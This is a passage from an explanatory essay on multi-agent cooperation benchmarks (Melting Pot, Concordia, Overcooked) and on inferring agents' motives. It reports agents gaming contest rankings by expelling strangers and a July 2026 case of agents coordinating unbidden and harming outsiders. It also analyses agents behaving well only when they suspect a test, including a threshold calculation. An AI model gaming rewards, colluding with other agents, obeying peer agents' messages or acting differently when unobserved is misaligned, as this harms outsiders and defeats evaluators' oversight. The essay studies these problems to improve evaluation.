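They also found that some scores were misleading by themselves. In one set of cooking tests, an agent acting at random beat every trained agent because it stayed out of its competent partners' way. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that it stretched the scoring scale, so all the trained agents appeared to do well although none had learned to cooperate.

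*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in 2023 that used four of the worlds. Teams could practise on 22 public tests, and the organisers ranked 23 final teams on 51 held-out ones. Eight teams beat the best earlier result. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each world, including a way to tell its own agents from strangers.

The organisers wanted agents that achieved their goals in ways that also benefited others, but they ranked each team only by how much its own agents earned. High-ranking teams often left strangers with little. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team removed the only stranger and then shared the territory. The ranking rewards this behaviour. For example, if three agents split a territory worth 90 points equally, each gets 30. If two teammates drive out the third agent, they get 45 each, and their team's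 score rises by half.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results using labels for the social abilities each test required. The top entries did especially well on tests that required none of the labelled abilities. Some lower-ranked entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates for particular abilities are uncertain because some labels applied to only a few tests and others always appeared together. But both the estimates and the recorded games indicate that a high rank was poor evidence that an entry treated others well.

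### Language-model agents in Concordia

Many of the same organisers then ran a contest for language-model agents, which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe. Concordia is a text-based simulator. Agents write what they want to do, and a program called the game master, which uses a language model, decides what happens. The contest had five environments:

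| Environment | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Agree on a pub with friends who prefer different ones, when some pubs may be closed |
| Haggling | Agree on prices with other merchants |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike |
| Reality Show | Talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma |
| State Formation | Form an alliance between two villages against raiders, and get the villagers to do their part |

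Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants supplied only the code around the model, which could manage the agent's memory, do calculations and set the prompts sent to the model. This kept teams from winning by paying for a better model.

The 14 held-out scenarios changed the time, the place, the number of players and the partners. As in Melting Pot, the agents took part both as residents and as visitors. Most partners offered opportunities to cooperate, but the organisers included some uncooperative ones to see whether agents could adapt to them.

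Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest, and only five were significantly better than the organisers' baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The gap between the best agents and the baseline was largest for persuasion. The worst agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is a large part of enforcing a norm.

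Persuasion matters because being willing to cooperate is often not enough in a group. A worker who strikes loses wages and gains nothing unless enough others join in. But the contest could not isolate the effect of persuasion well, because the organisers listed it as a requirement in every environment except Haggling. Its apparent effect may partly come from other differences between Haggling and the rest.

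The final round showed how much a ranking can depend on the partners. Five leading entries and the baseline agent played one another, and the entry that had ranked first in the earlier round came last, behind the baseline. Several entrants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the held-out ones, so they had probably tailored their agents too closely to the practice set.

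Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so these scores don't indicate what current models can do. They also measure cooperation more than altruism. Smith and colleagues designed most of the scenarios so that an agent would do well only by finding arrangements that benefited everyone, itself included, so an entirely selfish agent with good judgement could have scored highly.

### Many settings or many partners

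Researchers usually prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by training them with many different ones. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent only with itself, but in a very large number of settings.

The researchers began with a small game in which two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, an agent that trains with a copy of itself can learn a fixed rule, such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the reverse. An agent that trains with many partners can learn to take whichever square the other leaves, but it did badly when the researchers moved the squares. Agents that had trained with the squares in random places did well with unfamiliar partners, even in an arrangement they had never seen. They scored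 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner.

Jha and colleagues then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Their program could generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. They compared agents trained across these kitchens with agents trained in one kitchen by methods designed to prepare them for varied partners. They gave every method 3 billion training steps.

| Test | Result for agents trained in many kitchens |
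|---|---|
| Five standard kitchens, unfamiliar AI partners | Better than all the single-kitchen methods |
| 100 new kitchens, unfamiliar AI partners | Much better; the methods designed for varied partners scored zero |
| Two standard kitchens, human partners | Better than one method designed for varied partners, but not as good as the best |

The single-kitchen agents had practised in the standard kitchens, which were new to the agents trained in many kitchens. So in this game, varied settings seem to have helped more than varied partners. The standard kitchens were not entirely unfamiliar to the many-kitchen agents, though, because the program built their training kitchens from the wall plans of the five standard ones. Extra practice in a single kitchen improved agents' results there but worsened their results in new kitchens.

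The 80 human participants preferred the agents trained in many kitchens, even though another method earned more points. They found these agents more adaptable and less frustrating. The agents also bumped into people less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, sometimes earning fewer points as a result.

That looks considerate, but it may just be a habit that avoided collisions in many kitchens. We can't tell from this experiment, because both cooks always received the same reward. An agent never had to give up anything for its partner's sake, and no partner could gain by free-riding. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both are possible, Weis and colleagues found that agents needed varied partners to learn to cooperate. A world meant to produce altruism would probably need both varied partners and varied settings.

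### An unplanned case in July 2026

During internal tests at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents cooperated where the company had not intended them to. Some did so even though this hindered their own tasks, and the agents' actions harmed outsiders. Nobody had designed the tests to study altruism, so the case is a useful check on ideas from simulated societies.

OpenAI believes the agents' communication generalised from multi-agent training, in which agents can exchange messages while working on the same task. This plausibly explains why agents communicated when they were supposed to work alone. It does not by itself explain why some would give up their own success, since training an agent on its own reward should discourage that.

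A shared reward could explain the sacrifice. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a task, and each receives a reward equal to the number of tasks the group solves. If one agent abandons its task to help the other four, and their chances rise to 40% each, the expected number of solved tasks rises from 1 to 1.6. Training on the group's total would reinforce that choice, as the *λb* calculation predicts with *λ* = 1. An agent rewarded only for its own result would lose 0.2 in expected reward by helping.

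Agents trained on a shared reward might keep making sacrifices in a test that scored them separately. Similarly, shared-reward agents in Melting Pot kept cooperating with strangers who exploited them. But the evidence that these particular agents trained on a shared reward is indirect. The company has used team rewards for game-playing agents, including its Dota 2 team, but those were not language models. Developers often reward a language model only for its own answer.

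A rival explanation is that the agents were following instructions they found in their surroundings. When one agent divides a job among others, a helper may be able to succeed by following the instructions in its messages, without knowing how its part benefits the whole. Ants do something like this when they follow chemical trails, and parasites exploit them by imitating the signals. An agent with this habit might give up its own task in response to a request, without estimating whether anyone would benefit.

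The two explanations overlap. If a helper's reward depends on the result of the agent that gave it the work, the helper has a kind of shared reward. The remaining dispute is whether that reward taught the helper to pursue the group's success or to obey messages.

The developer could find out most directly by training several versions of the model, removing either the shared reward or the multi-agent tasks from each, and checking whether the sacrifices still occur. With a finished model, researchers could vary the request and the benefit separately in a harmless test:

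- A message asks an agent to give up its task, but the agent can see that this would help nobody. An agent pursuing the group's success should refuse, while one that follows instructions should comply.
- Giving up the task would clearly help the group, but nobody asks. An agent pursuing the group's success should do it, while one that follows instructions should carry on with its own work.

The agents' behaviour in July seems to give some support to both explanations, so each may be partly right. Neither requires the agents to have cared about people. An agent devoted to its group might harm outsiders to benefit it, and an obedient agent might harm them because another agent told it to.

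### Different motives behind the same training behaviour

Suppose an agent is trained only on choices where it can give up 1 point so that a fellow agent gains 5, and it is rewarded for giving. It would give if it cared about everyone, if it cared only about fellow agents, or if it had a habit of giving whenever a fellow agent asked. The table shows where these dispositions would lead to different choices.

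| Situation | Cares about everyone | Cares about fellow agents | Gives out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a fellow agent asks and would gain 5 | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| A human would gain 5 | Gives | Refuses | Depends on how similar the request looks |
| A fellow agent would gain 5, but a human would lose 10 | Refuses | Gives | Gives |
| A fellow agent asks, but would gain nothing | Refuses | Refuses | Gives |

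Only the case in the first row occurs in training, and all three dispositions earn the same reward there, so more training of the same kind would not favour one over another. The agent's final disposition might depend on what it learned earlier, or on which disposition is easiest to learn.

Varied simulations can help by including the cases in the other rows. An agent that has memorised a route through one kitchen will do badly across a billion different kitchens, and an agent that obeys every request would do badly if many requests were harmful. But Jha and colleagues' program changed only the kitchens. To separate these motives, a designer would have to vary who gains, who loses, who asks and whether the helper gets anything back. The designer should also include free-riders, or the agents may learn to help in a way that anyone can exploit.

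Each new situation rules out some dispositions, but others will still fit the agent's behaviour. An agent might learn to care only about fellow agents and the kinds of outsider it met in training. Designers can check for this by holding back a whole type of situation from training. For example, if the outsiders in training can lose only property, the test could include outsiders who could lose their health. A test that only rearranges familiar situations, as the contest organisers suspected theirs did, is much easier to pass.

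This approach has a serious limit if agents can tell a simulation from the real world. Varying the simulations would not help, because an agent could behave well whenever it detects a simulation and differently everywhere else, and its test results would still be perfect. Like Ofria's digital organisms, it could do this without intending to deceive.

Cannell designed his simboxes to prevent this, but they would hardly work for today's language models, which have read a great deal about simulations and AI tests.

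Keeping agents unsure whether they are being tested might improve their behaviour, but it would not reveal their motives. Suppose a selfish agent expects to lose 100 points if it misbehaves in a test and to gain 10 if it misbehaves in the real world. If *p* is the probability it assigns to being tested, good behaviour has the better expected score when 100*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* is above about 9%. The agent would behave well while it had reasonable doubts, but if it became 99% sure that it was in the real world, it would expect to gain by misbehaving.

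Mistaking the real world for a simulation is also dangerous, because an agent that cares about people may then treat their losses as points in a game.

If agents can reliably recognise simulations, running more simulations adds little evidence about how they will behave elsewhere. Developers could instead watch agents in real use, as Ofria ended up doing with his main population. They could start with work in which the agents can do little damage. They could also study the internal computations that lead agents to help.
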